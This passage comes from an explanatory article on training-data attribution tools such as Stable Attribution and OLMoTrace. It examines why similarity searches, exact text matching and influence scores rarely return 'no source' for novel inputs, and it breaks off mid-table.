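# Can an attribution tool say that no source exists? Testing source claims about novel inputs

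## What attribution tools claim and what counts as a novel input

An attribution tool takes an item, such as a picture, a paragraph or a stretch of code, and names training data as its source. Training data are the examples a machine-learning model learned from, such as captioned pictures for an image generator or text for a language model. Artists want these tools so they can claim credit or payment when a generator draws on their work. Developers want to find out why a model gave a bad answer, and lawyers want to find out whether an output copies someone's work. All of them need a tool that names the right source when there is one and returns nothing when there isn't. Many tools always return a source, because they rank everything they hold and show the top of the list.

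Stable Attribution, a website that opened in early February 2023, publicly ran into this problem. Anton Troynikov, a co-founder of Chroma, built it with colleagues for pictures made with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written prompts. A visitor uploaded a picture and got back a gallery of images from Stable Diffusion's training data, presented as the picture's sources, and a form for naming an image's maker.

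### From "most similar" to "most influential"

Chroma's *Anton Teaches Packy AI Ep. 6* (2023) described the tool as able to identify the training images "which most contributed" to any Stable Diffusion picture. The explanation on the tool's site, *Stable Attribution*, first made a weaker claim, that version 1 of the algorithm found the most similar examples in the training data. It then equated similarity with influence, saying that the generated picture is usually new but that, because of the way training works, "the most influential images are the most visually similar ones". FlowingData, a blog about data visualisation, wrote that the tool tried to identify a picture's source images by looking for the most similar training images. Analytics India Magazine's *Find the Real AI Artists with This Powerful New Tool* said that the images the tool found were "used to create" the picture.

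Troynikov explained the reasoning to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and Science Times' *How Stable Attribution Creates AI-Generated Art, Determines Artist?* (2023) retold it. Stable Diffusion works on vectors, lists of numbers that stand for images. Training adds random noise to the vector of each training image, and the model learns to turn a noisier vector into a slightly less noisy one, using the caption as a guide, to get as close as possible to the original. By this reasoning, a picture from the finished model should have a vector close to those of the training images that influenced it most, so the closest vectors identify its sources.

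That last step doesn't follow. Even if influential images resemble the output, an image can resemble the output without having influenced it. A training set of billions of images will contain many sunsets close to any generated sunset, and perhaps none of them made a difference to it. The premise that influential images resemble the output is also doubtful. According to the site itself, the model learns general concepts, such as what people look like, from millions of images at once, and it is hard to see why the nearest few should get the credit.

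People who tried the tool had more practical doubts. For PC Gamer's *Put a name to the artwork behind AI art*, a journalist asked Stable Diffusion for a giant PC roaming the woods in search of parts to eat, then uploaded the image to the tool. Its suggested sources included a product banner and an image from a vocational school in Spain. A user who had posted the text of *Stable Attribution* on the Open Education Global forum could see elements of some source images in an example, but could not say how the generator had used them. The user also relayed a suspicion that the tool was finding lookalikes.

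Alex Champandard, an AI expert quoted by PC Gamer, answered the critics on 6 February by arguing that every generative tool should have such a check by default, so that users can learn whether their output infringes on training data. This argument supports a tool that finds lookalikes, rather than one that identifies sources. Somebody who wants to avoid selling a near-copy needs to see the nearest lookalikes, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether those lookalikes influenced the output.

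The tool's creator then issued a correction on Twitter, saying that there was "a lot of room for improvement" and that the tool did not work as intended on images that no AI had made. This is a serious limitation. A photograph from somebody's phone has no sources in Stable Diffusion's training data, so the right result is an empty gallery, but a search for the most similar images cannot return an empty gallery unless somebody sets a minimum score. The site later closed.

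### Training sets, indexes and similarity scores

A tool searches an index, the collection of items that it holds, and the index need not be the training set. Stable Attribution could index a copy of Stable Diffusion's training data because LAION, the dataset in question, is public. OpenAI kept the training data of its generator DALL-E 2 to itself, so no outsider could build the same tool for it. *reversediffusion.xyz*, a website that places new Stable Diffusion pictures on a map beside training images, covers 625,000 images from a LAION collection of billions. (Its makers write only that the features of neighbouring images "may have influenced" the output, which is a good deal more careful.)

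An index can also contain material that was not in the model's training data. The "double-check" feature in Google's Gemini app compares parts of an answer with results from Google Search. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) points out that those results change all the time and are not identical to Gemini's training data.

To compare one picture with millions of others, a tool first turns each of them into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the item. The crudest list is the picture's own pixels. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, scaled every image to 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 196,608 numbers, and took the ordinary straight-line distance between two such lists. They also used the more common approach, in which a neural network produces a list that reflects what the picture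 shows, so that two photographs of dogs come out close together even if their pixels differ. Tools usually compare these learned lists by direction. For embeddings $a$ and $b$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. That number is the similarity score. The tool computes it for the items in the index, sorts them, and shows the top few.

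A high rank therefore depends on what the embedding captures. *ProMark* (Asnani et al., 2024) gives the example of a generated picture of a green lizard, which a similarity search matched to a generic green image with no lizard in it.

### Five kinds of tool

Exact text search looks for stretches of the input that occur word for word in the index. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, does this across the full training data of the institute's OLMo language models, about 3.2 billion documents.

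Embedding search ranks items by similarity score, as Stable Attribution did. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built an embedding search into Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. They present it as the way to answer "Where is the output coming from?", but a few paragraphs later they label it "Similarity not causation". Stable Attribution had the same gap between question and method, but Steerling-8B's developers point it out themselves. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) narrows the gap with an embedding search whose embeddings are trained to approximate influence, so near neighbours are estimates of influential images rather than just lookalikes.

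Influence scores estimate how much a model's behaviour on an item depends on each piece of training data. quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?*, the guide to a software toolkit, describes several ways to compute these scores. Some methods estimate the effect of removing an item and retraining the model, since actually retraining a large model would take too much computation. Others add up how much each item helped reduce the model's error during training, or study a simpler stand-in model.

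Classifiers pick a source from a fixed list, such as a list of artists. ProMark is roughly this kind of tool. It embeds a different watermark in each group of training images, and the watermark detected in a generated image indicates which group, such as images of lizards, influenced it. Without a "none of these" option, a classifier always outputs a source from its list.

Language models can also generate citations to their own sources as part of an answer. Liu and colleagues mention work by Khalifa and others, who trained models to cite documents from their training data.

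### The four claims a match can make

A match is any item that a tool returns, before anyone interprets it. It may show *resemblance*, meaning the item looks or reads like the input; *presence*, meaning it was in the training set; *influence*, meaning the model would have produced a different output without it; or *support*, meaning it backs up the claims in the output.

An example from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) is enough to distinguish the four. Someone asks a language model for the diameter of the moon, and the model answers "3,475 kilometers". We can now imagine four documents.

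| Document | Resemblance | Presence | Influence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A page that went online after training, with the misprint "3,745 kilometers" | yes | no | no | no |
| A soup recipe from the training set that made no difference to the answer | no | yes | no | no |
| A style guide from the training set, without which the model would have answered in miles | no | yes | yes | no |
| An observatory's table that went online after training and lists the moon's radius as 1,737.4 kilometers | no | no | no | yes |

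Of the four claims in the table, only influence implies another claim, presence. A document can influence a model through training only if it was in the training data. (A document that a user pastes into the prompt can also change the answer, but that effect doesn't show what was in the training data.)

Researchers have made some of these distinctions under other names. Worledge and colleagues call support "corroborative" attribution and influence "contributive" attribution. They note that a supporting source need not be in the training data, and that methods for measuring influence may flag training documents whose content is unrelated to the output, as with the style guide. For images, Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, distinguish "visual" analysis, in which a source's impact is inferred from its likeness to the output, from "counterfactual" analysis, which is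 based on what the model would have made had the source not existed.

Even careful developers can confuse these claims. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as a cause of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. The remaining claims are resemblance and presence, and an exact match in a complete index establishes both for the matching words. Yet in the same paper they justify searching by shared wording with the heuristic that such documents "are likely to be influential", and they suggest using the tool for fact-checking. Both may be reasonable as a way to start looking, but the heuristic is a milder form of Stable Attribution's inference from similarity to influence.

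### Four situations that people call novel

A novel input is an item that was not itself in the training set. This definition covers four different situations, and a tool that always shows its best matches will return much the same kind of list in all of them.

The model may never have produced the item, as when somebody uploads a phone photograph to Stable Attribution. One can still ask whether the photograph resembles anything in the training set, but not whether the training data influenced the model's output, because there is no output that different training data could have changed.

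Alternatively, the model did produce the item, but the training set contains nothing like it. How often this happens depends heavily on the measure of likeness. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to compare a language model's moral judgments with the training data and reports little word-for-word overlap. Of the words that did overlap, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. A decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning before it, so length accounts for some of that difference. A lack of shared wording also doesn't rule out that the model had read the same argument in other words.

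Copied code can look novel to an exact search if its names have been changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) renamed the identifiers in code (the names programmers give to variables and functions) and then searched for the original. On passages longer than 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the comparison method on a measure of how near the top of the list the true source appears. Each changed name breaks the passage into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer comes first.

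In the third situation, the training set contains a lookalike that did not cause the output. Dai and Gifford generated a landscape with a model trained on 50,000 artworks, and the closest training image by pixel distance was *View of Castel Gandolfo*, by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. When they removed the influence of all Jones's work from the model and generated the picture again, it was largely unchanged. A tool that returned the Jones painting would correctly identify a similar image in the training set but wrongly imply that it influenced the output.

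Finally, the source may exist but be missing from the index. Somepalli and colleagues (2023) showed in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* that Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduces training images. The matches they display come from LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of the LAION data. If the original of a copied picture had been outside that subset, the search would have missed it and returned the next best image. An empty result would have been correct for the index but wrong for the training set. A tester who labels such an input as having no source will score the tool's failure to find the source as a correct answer.

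### What "no source exists" means

Worledge and colleagues define attribution in a way that leaves room for an empty answer. Take a piece of output $z$ that needs a source, a collection $D$ of possible sources, a rule $v$ that scores how well a source $s$ fits $z$, and a cut-off $\alpha$. For that one piece, their definition comes to

$$\text{sources}(z)=\{s\in D : v(z,s)\ge\alpha\},$$

that is, every item in the collection whose score reaches the cut-off. If no item reaches it, the set is empty, and the tool should abstain, which means returning "no source found" instead of a match. Madsen and colleagues, by contrast, define Steerling-8B's retrieval as the $k$ training examples with the highest similarity. There is no cut-off in that definition, so the answer is never empty.

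Under this formula, "no source exists" is incomplete until we specify $D$, $v$ and $\alpha$, which differ in each of the four claims.

For resemblance, "no source" means that nothing in the collection reaches the cut-off on the chosen similarity measure. A different embedding may produce a different result for the same picture.

For presence, "no source exists" means that the item does not occur in the training set. A tester with a complete index can settle this after deciding whether a cropped or resized copy counts as the same item. By definition, a novel input does not occur in the training set as a whole, but parts of it may, as when a new paragraph contains a sentence from the training set.

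For influence, Dai and Gifford call an output attributable to a unit of training data if, all else equal, leaving out that unit would have made the model generate something different. If there is no such unit, the output is unattributable. A unit can be one image, all the pictures of one person, or everything by one artist, so an output with no source among single images might still have one among artists. In practice, small uncontrolled effects change the picture a little every time, so Dai and Gifford have to replace "different" with "different enough", which again requires a cut-off.

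When a tool looks for support, "no source exists" means that no document in a collection the reader trusts backs up the statement. The collection need not be the training set. Under a common test cited by Worledge and colleagues, a source P supports a statement s if one can truthfully say "According to P, s." An unreliable web page can pass this test, so a false statement may have a supporting source. The collection may also contain no source for a true statement.

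An output without a single source still depends on the training data as a whole. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text to Image Models*, put "novel" in quotation marks because such images are "necessarily a reflection of the training data". In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai describes the test as taking away one piece of data at a time, and argues that if the output never changes, it makes little sense to attribute it to any one piece. This is right about individual pieces, but the output can still depend on several of them together. Suppose the training set holds two copies of a photograph, and either is enough for the model to reproduce it. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, but if both are removed, the model can no longer reproduce the photograph.

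Dai and Gifford conjecture that something like this happens on a large scale, because large training sets repeat the same features many times. The makers of Stable Attribution had listed redundancy in the training data as one reason for their tool's errors, and thought the problem solvable. Paul Melcher, in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* (2026), applies the point to famous paintings. If a model renders a recognisable Mona Lisa, the information came from the training data, and deleting one file leaves all the other reproductions, crops and descriptions in place.

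Dai and Gifford observe that naming the entire training set as the source would always be correct, but trivial. They found that influence fades as training sets grow, even when the unit of attribution is a whole person or artist, so any unit that escapes the effect would have to be coarser than that. Their experiments cover image generators that work by removing noise, as Stable Diffusion does. MIT notes that it is still an open question whether language models behave the same way.

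## Why a search for sources almost always finds something

The simplest embedding search compares the input with every item in the index, sorts the items by similarity score, and returns the top $k$, where the developer chose $k$ in advance (10, for example). The scores determine only which items come back and in what order, so if the index holds at least $k$ items, the search returns exactly $k$, even when every score is low. This is why Stable Attribution could not return an empty gallery.

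The same search can return copies for one model and lookalikes for another. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli and colleagues compared image generators trained on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They found the most similar training photograph for each of 10,000 generated faces, then inspected the closest matches. The models trained on 300 and 3,000 photographs had plainly copied some of them. For the model trained on 30,000, the closest matches were very similar faces but not the same pictures. The search found a best match for every generated face in all three cases, and somebody had to look at the pairs to tell copies from lookalikes.

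### How the best score grows with the index

Adding an item to an index can raise the best score but never lower it. The best score therefore tends to rise as the index grows, even if every new item is irrelevant.

Suppose that an input has no source, and that its scores against the $N$ items in the index follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then the expected value of the best score $M$ satisfies

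$$E[M]\le \mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The proof is short. For any $t>0$, $e^{tM}$ is one of the terms $e^{tX_1},\dots,e^{tX_N}$, where $X_i$ is the score of item $i$, so it is at most their sum. Each term has expectation $e^{t\mu+t^2\sigma^2/2}$, so $E[e^{tM}]\le N e^{t\mu+t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Jensen's inequality gives $e^{tE[M]}\le E[e^{tM}]$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$,

$$E[M]\le \mu+\frac{\ln N}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

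and the right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}/\sigma$, which gives the bound.

| Items in the index | Upper bound on the expected best score | Approximate expected best score, if scores are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | $\mu+3.7\sigma$ | $\mu+3.2\sigma$ |
| 1 million | $\mu+5.3\sigma$ | $\mu+4.9\sigma$ |
| 1 billion | $\mu+6.4\sigma$ | $\mu+6.1\sigma$ |

The bound holds even if the scores depend on one another, but dependence can keep the best score well below it. Real indexes contain many near-copies, whose scores rise and fall together. A million copies of one photograph give a search only one chance of a high score, so the table overstates the best score a repetitive index would produce. The normal distribution is also an idealisation. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, whereas a normal distribution has no upper limit. A new picture of a sunset will also score well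 against thousands of old ones, so there are probably more high scores than the normal curve predicts, and the best score is probably higher.

The highest score among irrelevant items rises by only about 1.2 standard deviations when an index grows from a million items to a billion, but that is enough to make a fixed cut-off unreliable. If a developer shows only items that score at least 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, about one irrelevant item in 53 million will qualify. An input without a source will then usually bring up nothing in an index of a million items, but an average of 19 irrelevant items in an index of a billion. The developer therefore has to reset the cut-off whenever the index grows.

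Some scoring methods give each item several opportunities to match by chance. One method that Somepalli and colleagues used splits each picture's embedding into chunks, compares the corresponding chunks of two pictures, and keeps only the highest result. They did this because a generated image might take a car from one training picture and a tree from another, and a comparison of whole pictures could miss both. But an unrelated picture can also get a high score if just one of its chunks happens to match.

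### Near neighbours, far neighbours and hubs

If an embedding has many dimensions (a long list of numbers), a score five standard deviations above the mean may not be decisive. For example, the cosine similarity between two lists of 1,024 numbers that point in random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or about 0.03. Among a million such lists, the best match to an input scores at most about 0.16 on average, where a perfect match scores 1. That score is about five standard deviations above the mean, but the list is still nearly at right angles to the input.

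In the late 1990s Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general result of this kind for distances. Let $D$ be the distance from an input to a randomly chosen item, and let $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ be the distances to the nearest and the farthest item in an index of fixed size. Suppose that for some $p>0$

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{D^p}{E[D^p]}\right)\to 0$$

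as the number of dimensions grows, which means that the spread of the distances shrinks relative to their average. Then for every $\varepsilon>0$

$$P\big(D_{\max}\le(1+\varepsilon)D_{\min}\big)\to 1.$$

The nearest item ends up almost as far away as the farthest because each distance, divided by the same typical value, converges to 1. Since the number of items is fixed, the smallest and largest of these ratios also converge to 1, and so does $D_{\max}/D_{\min}$. The condition holds when the dimensions are independent and identically distributed, and in several cases where they are correlated.

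Beyer and colleagues ran 1,000 queries against a million random points to see how few dimensions would produce the effect. The farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. They also tested about 13,500 real images, each reduced to 64 numbers describing its colours. For 15% of the queries, at least half of the images were no more than three times as far away as the nearest one.

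None of this applies directly to a modern attribution tool. The theorem keeps the number of items fixed while the dimensions grow, whereas a tool usually adds items while its dimensions stay fixed. A trained embedding also places similar pictures together, so its points are far from random. Beyer and colleagues stress that nearest neighbours can be meaningful in high dimensions, and they give conditions under which this happens. An exact copy of the input is at distance 0, so it stands out in any number of dimensions. A query inside a tight cluster has neighbours much closer than everything else. Points that lie on a plane behave like points in two dimensions, even if each has a hundred coordinates.

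An input with a near-copy in the index meets one of these conditions, but a novel input may meet none of them. Beyer and colleagues point out that if nothing guarantees that the query falls inside a cluster, choosing the nearest cluster is as doubtful as choosing the nearest point. A developer who tests a tool on cropped and resized training images is using the inputs for which nearest-neighbour search works best, so good results are weak evidence of how the tool will handle a new picture. Beyer and colleagues advised checking the distances before trusting the ranking. If the nearest item is not much closer than the average item, it may not be worth reporting.

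In high dimensions, a nearest-neighbour search also returns some items much more often than others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point in a data set appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the other points. The average count is always $k$, because each point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours. In three dimensions, most counts are close to $k$. As the number of dimensions increases, a few points, called hubs, become nearest neighbours of a large number of points, while others are nearest neighbours of hardly any.

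Radovanović and colleagues measured this lopsidedness by skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few values are very large. For 10,000 uniformly distributed points and $k=5$, using straight-line distance, the skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. For normally distributed points it reached 19.2 in 100 dimensions. The effect was weaker in real data, but most of the 50 real data sets they examined had positive skewness, and it tended to increase with the number of dimensions (a rank correlation of 0.62). Cosine similarity prevented the skew for the normally distributed points but not for the uniform ones, and they do not expect such exceptions in most practical settings.

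In an attribution tool, a hub would be a training picture that comes up as a "source" for many unrelated inputs. Users could easily conclude that the picture had shaped the model, and a payment scheme based on such matches would reward its owner, when the picture may only have a central position among the embeddings. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not arise if a point's neighbours are all the points within a fixed distance, so the rule that every input must have $k$ neighbours is part of the cause.

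### Scores turned into shares

Raw similarity scores at least give a careful reader something to be suspicious of. A tool can remove even that by converting them into shares that add up to 100%. The simplest way is to divide each score by the total of the scores shown:

$$w_i=\frac{s_i}{s_1+s_2+\dots+s_k}.$$

Suppose a tool shows three items. For one input all three are poor matches, and for another all three are strong.

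| Item | Score, poor matches | Share | Score, strong matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 40% | 0.90 | 40% |
| B | 0.10 | 33% | 0.75 | 33% |
| C | 0.08 | 27% | 0.60 | 27% |

The strong scores are 7.5 times the poor ones, but the shares are identical because multiplying every score by the same number cancels out in the division. A reader who sees only the shares cannot tell the two inputs apart.

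Another common conversion, the softmax, can make things worse. It replaces each score $s_i$ with $e^{s_i/\tau}$ before dividing by the total, and a small $\tau$ exaggerates the differences between scores. With $\tau=0.02$, the three poor scores become 67%, 24% and 9%, so item A seems to account for two-thirds of the picture even though its similarity is only 0.12. Scores of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88 give the same three percentages, because adding a constant to every score cancels out too.

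A partial remedy is to include "no source" as an entry with its own score. If that score is 0.70 and the tool uses simple division, the poor matches receive 12%, 10% and 8%, and "no source" receives 70%. With the strong matches, "no source" falls to 24%. The shares now partly reflect how good the matches are, but they also depend on the choice of 0.70, which somebody has to justify with inputs known to have no source.

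### Exact search and the five steps of OLMoTrace

An exact text search could in principle find nothing, since a document either contains a phrase or does not. OLMoTrace uses this kind of search, and Liu and colleagues describe it in five steps.

1. The tool splits the text into tokens and finds every run of tokens, or span, that occurs word for word in the training data. A span may not begin or end in the middle of a word, may not continue past the end of a sentence or line, and may not be part of a longer span that also qualifies.
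2. It scores each span by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. For a text of $L$ tokens it keeps the $\lceil 0.05L\rceil$ spans with the lowest scores, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. It retrieves up to ten passages from the training data for each span it has kept, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans into a single highlight, and merges passages that come from the same document.
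5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard measure of how well a document's words fit a query. The query here is the user's prompt together with the model's answer. Brighter colours mark the documents and spans that rank as more relevant.

Step 1 has no minimum match length, so a single ordinary word counts as a match if no longer span containing it occurs in the training data. The search returns nothing only if none of the text's complete words appears anywhere in the data's 4.6 trillion tokens, which doesn't happen with normal English text.

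The filter in step 2 doesn't change this, because it keeps a set number of spans, however commonplace they are. That number is 5% of the text's length in tokens, rounded up. The model answers that Liu and colleagues used for testing averaged 458 tokens, and from an answer of that length the tool keeps 23 spans, provided step 1 found that many. This is again top-$k$ ranking, with a $k$ that grows with the length of the text.

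A low score in step 2 also doesn't mean that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Multiplying the frequencies assumes that writers choose each token independently. Take a phrase of eight tokens, each of which makes up one-thousandth of the training data. Its score is $10^{-24}$, so if the tokens were independent, there would be almost no chance of finding the phrase in 4.6 trillion tokens. But people write in stock phrases, and phrases of that length recur all the time. Liu and colleagues chose the score to keep the display uncluttered and pick out spans that are likely to be interesting. They had tried keeping the longest spans instead, and found that the retrieved documents were less relevant.

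Step 4 can even highlight text that occurs in no document. Suppose one document contains the first six words of a sentence, another contains the last six, and the two spans overlap by two words. The tool merges them into one highlight, even if no document contains the combined text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) points this out and introduces a version of the tool that merges two spans only if the combined text also occurs in the training data.

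Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rate the documents at the top of the list for 98 conversations, on a scale from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document scored 1.82 on average and the first five scored 1.50. If a score of 2 or 3 counts as relevant, 63% of the first documents were relevant, and 55% of the first five. A human expert rated an earlier version of the tool slightly higher than GPT-4o did, with an average of 1.90 against 1.73 for the first document.

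In more than a third of the conversations, the first document was on another topic, was too general, or gave too little information to judge. Even a perfect score would show only that the document is about the right subject. A page about the symptoms of breast cancer can be on topic without having contributed to a model's answer about them. The paper also warns against reading the results as causes or citations. All 98 texts were answers from OLMo models, so the ratings don't show what the tool does with writing that has no source in the training data.

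### What happens with new human writing

Liu and colleagues report no test on human writing known to be absent from the training data. Barmina and colleagues come closest to such a test. They built SimpleTrace, an open reimplementation of OLMoTrace's matching procedure, to measure how much training text language models reproduce. They also ran it on the human-written sentences they used as prompts, to find out how long a match can be by chance.

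Some of these were everyday sentences from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers. The others came from material that the models had not seen, such as Wikipedia articles created after the training data. Barmina and colleagues first removed every sentence that occurred as a whole in the index. Of 2,000 English sentences from Tatoeba, they had to remove 358 when the index was Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text with about 464 billion tokens. When the index was Dolma 3, which is mostly web pages and has about 6 trillion tokens, they had to remove 826. Two in five everyday sentences were already there, word for word. (Tatoeba is a public collection, so some of these may be real copies and not coincidences, and the two indexes differ in more than size.)

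The sentences that remained still partly matched text in the index. The longest match averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, depending on the index and the set of sentences. The sentences averaged 11 to 15 tokens, so a single match typically covered half to two-thirds of a sentence that was not in the index. Among the sentences from unseen sources, 0.8% had a match of at least 20 tokens in Dolma 3, and the longest match was 49 tokens.

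Unlike OLMoTrace, SimpleTrace requires at least four tokens for a match and lets a match continue past the end of a sentence. On short sentences, though, Barmina and colleagues found that the two procedures highlight almost the same tokens. A larger limitation is that they tested single sentences, while people usually give OLMoTrace several paragraphs. A new essay of 458 tokens, with sentences of about 13 tokens, has some 35 sentences. If each contributes one match of ordinary length, there are more than enough to fill all 23 places. OLMoTrace can therefore be expected to highlight matches in ordinary new prose, though nobody seems to have published a test of this.

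An exact search that requires longer matches can return nothing for new prose. *Data Portraits* (2023) describes a tool that stores strings from a training set in a Bloom filter, a compact record that can check whether it holds a given string, with a small rate of false matches. The tool looks for matching 50-character strings and for chains of them that form a longer passage. In a test on New York Times text that was new to the training set, it found some single strings but no chains. A few of these matches were filter errors, at a rate of about 7 in 10,000. The other strings really were in the training set, presumably because newspapers use long stock phrases.

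Barmina and colleagues also checked their main results by counting only matches of at least 50 tokens. They took that length from earlier research and say they did not calibrate it on comparable text from outside the training data. They could hardly have used their own sentences for this, since very few were close to 50 tokens long.

Without a minimum length, the number of matches means little unless it can be compared with the number in new human writing. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) compared a model's text with human documents written after the cut-off date of the model's training data. For runs of more than four tokens, the model's text repeated the training data more often than the human documents did. Similarly, *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) matched books, poems and famous speeches against 900 million web documents and found that the human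 texts contained far more unusual combinations of words than the models' texts. Famous speeches are a poor stand-in for writing without a source because websites quote them so often, but this would make the human texts look less original, so it does not undermine the finding. Both comparisons show an excess of matches in machine-written text as a whole, which is not evidence that any single highlighted phrase was copied.

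### Why an empty result is not proof either

Exact search depends entirely on wording, and it reliably finds a source whose wording survives intact. Barmina and colleagues took 360 passages from indexed documents and searched for them, and SimpleTrace returned the original document for 357. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents, and every document SimpleTrace returned for them contained the passage.

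*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, the study of renamed code, shows that small changes can disturb the search for a source. In each fragment, Gurioli and colleagues considered every word that was longer than three characters and occurred more than twice, and gave it a 20% chance of being replaced throughout the fragment with a random string. They then searched for the original among 100,000 files and calculated the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position of the true source in the list. The measure is 100% if the source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

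| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

The hybrid search, which Gurioli and colleagues propose, uses embeddings to find the 100 most similar files and then reorders them by how many short pieces of code they share with the fragment, so one changed name does less damage. OLMoTrace did better on fragments of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed word. The comparison may exaggerate the difference on longer fragments, because the OLMoTrace results are for renamed code, while the hybrid's seem to come from a mixture in which only half of the fragments went through the renaming step. Even so, a tool that puts the true source so far down the list after a few name changes cannot establish that a piece of code has no source. Programmers who adapt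 borrowed code usually change names, and a language model may do the same.

The hybrid search has the opposite weakness, because it always has 100 candidates to rank. Gurioli and colleagues cut every fragment in the experiment from a known file in the index, so the right answer was never "none". They also asked a language model to rate the wrong top results from 1 (independent of the fragment) to 5 (clearly derived from it). The average rose from about 1.4 for the shortest fragments to 2.6 for the longest. The researchers took this similarity as a sign that the wrong file "may have influenced the generation process", although no model had generated the fragments. The result shows that files resemble each other, and that a similarity search can return a wrong file that looks plausible enough for the search's own developers to suggest it had an influence.

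Exact search works less well on prose than on code, because people can say the same thing in different words. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) gives the example of "vicarious trauma", which other writers call "secondary traumatic stress" or "compassion fatigue". An exact search for the first phrase will miss a document that uses only the others. The system therefore uses a language model to suggest such alternatives and searches for those too. In a test with 301 queries, searching for only the query's key terms reached 70% of the relevant documents on average, and adding the alternatives and other associated terms raised this to 85%.

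The broader search also matched far more irrelevant text. The average query had 228 relevant documents, but its search terms matched about 3.8 million. To make the results usable, Ruckdeschel and colleagues narrow the search to at most 40,000 matches, use embeddings to select the 1,000 most similar documents, and have another model rank the best 100. The system is then ranking by similarity again. It can find a source that is worded differently, which OLMoTrace cannot, but it loses the one advantage of exact search, a clear criterion for finding nothing.

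## What influence scores say about an input with no source

The searches described so far compare an input with stored items and ignore the model's behavior. Influence scores instead estimate, without retraining the model, how much better or worse it would predict the input if one training example had been missing. Developers most often compute these scores with influence functions, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics.

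### From two gradients to a score

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss on an item measures how badly it predicts that item. An influence function scores training example $i$ for a query in four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the query, $g_q$. This is a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly.
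2. Compute the same kind of gradient for the training example, $g_i$.
3. Multiply $g_i$ by the inverse of the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian describes how sharply the training loss curves. Where it is nearly flat, removing one example moves the parameters a long way.
4. Take the dot product of the result with $g_q$.

The score is therefore

$$I_i=g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i,$$

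and removing example $i$ from a training set of $n$ examples should raise the loss on the query by about $I_i/n$. The reason is that the training gradients cancel out when the average loss is at its minimum. Removing example $i$ leaves $-g_i/n$ uncancelled, so the parameters have to move by a step $\Delta$ for which $H\Delta=g_i/n$. A positive score means that the example helped the model predict the query. (Some papers put a minus sign in front of the formula, which reverses the meaning.)

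The formula uses the model's loss on the query, whether or not the model produced the query. A phone photograph or a new essay therefore gets a full set of scores if the model can compute a loss for it. These scores concern how well the model predicts the item and don't show where it came from.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $a+bx$, with loss $\tfrac12(y-a-bx)^2$, and its training set is the five points in the table below. The best fit is $a=10$, $b=3$. Point C lies 6 above this line and looks like a recording error. A point with error $r=y-(a+bx)$ has the gradient $(-r,-rx)$, and averaging the second derivatives over the five points gives

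$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a query at $x=3$, $y=20$, the model predicts 19, so the error is 1 and $g_q=(-1,-3)$. Point C has $g_C=(-6,0)$ and $H^{-1}g_C=(-6,0)$, so $I_C=(-1)(-6)+(-3)(0)=6$. The table also gives the scores for queries at $x=-1$ and $x=10$, where $y$ is again 1 above the line.

| Training point | $x$ | $y$ | Error | Score, query at 3 | Score, query at −1 | Score, query at 10 |
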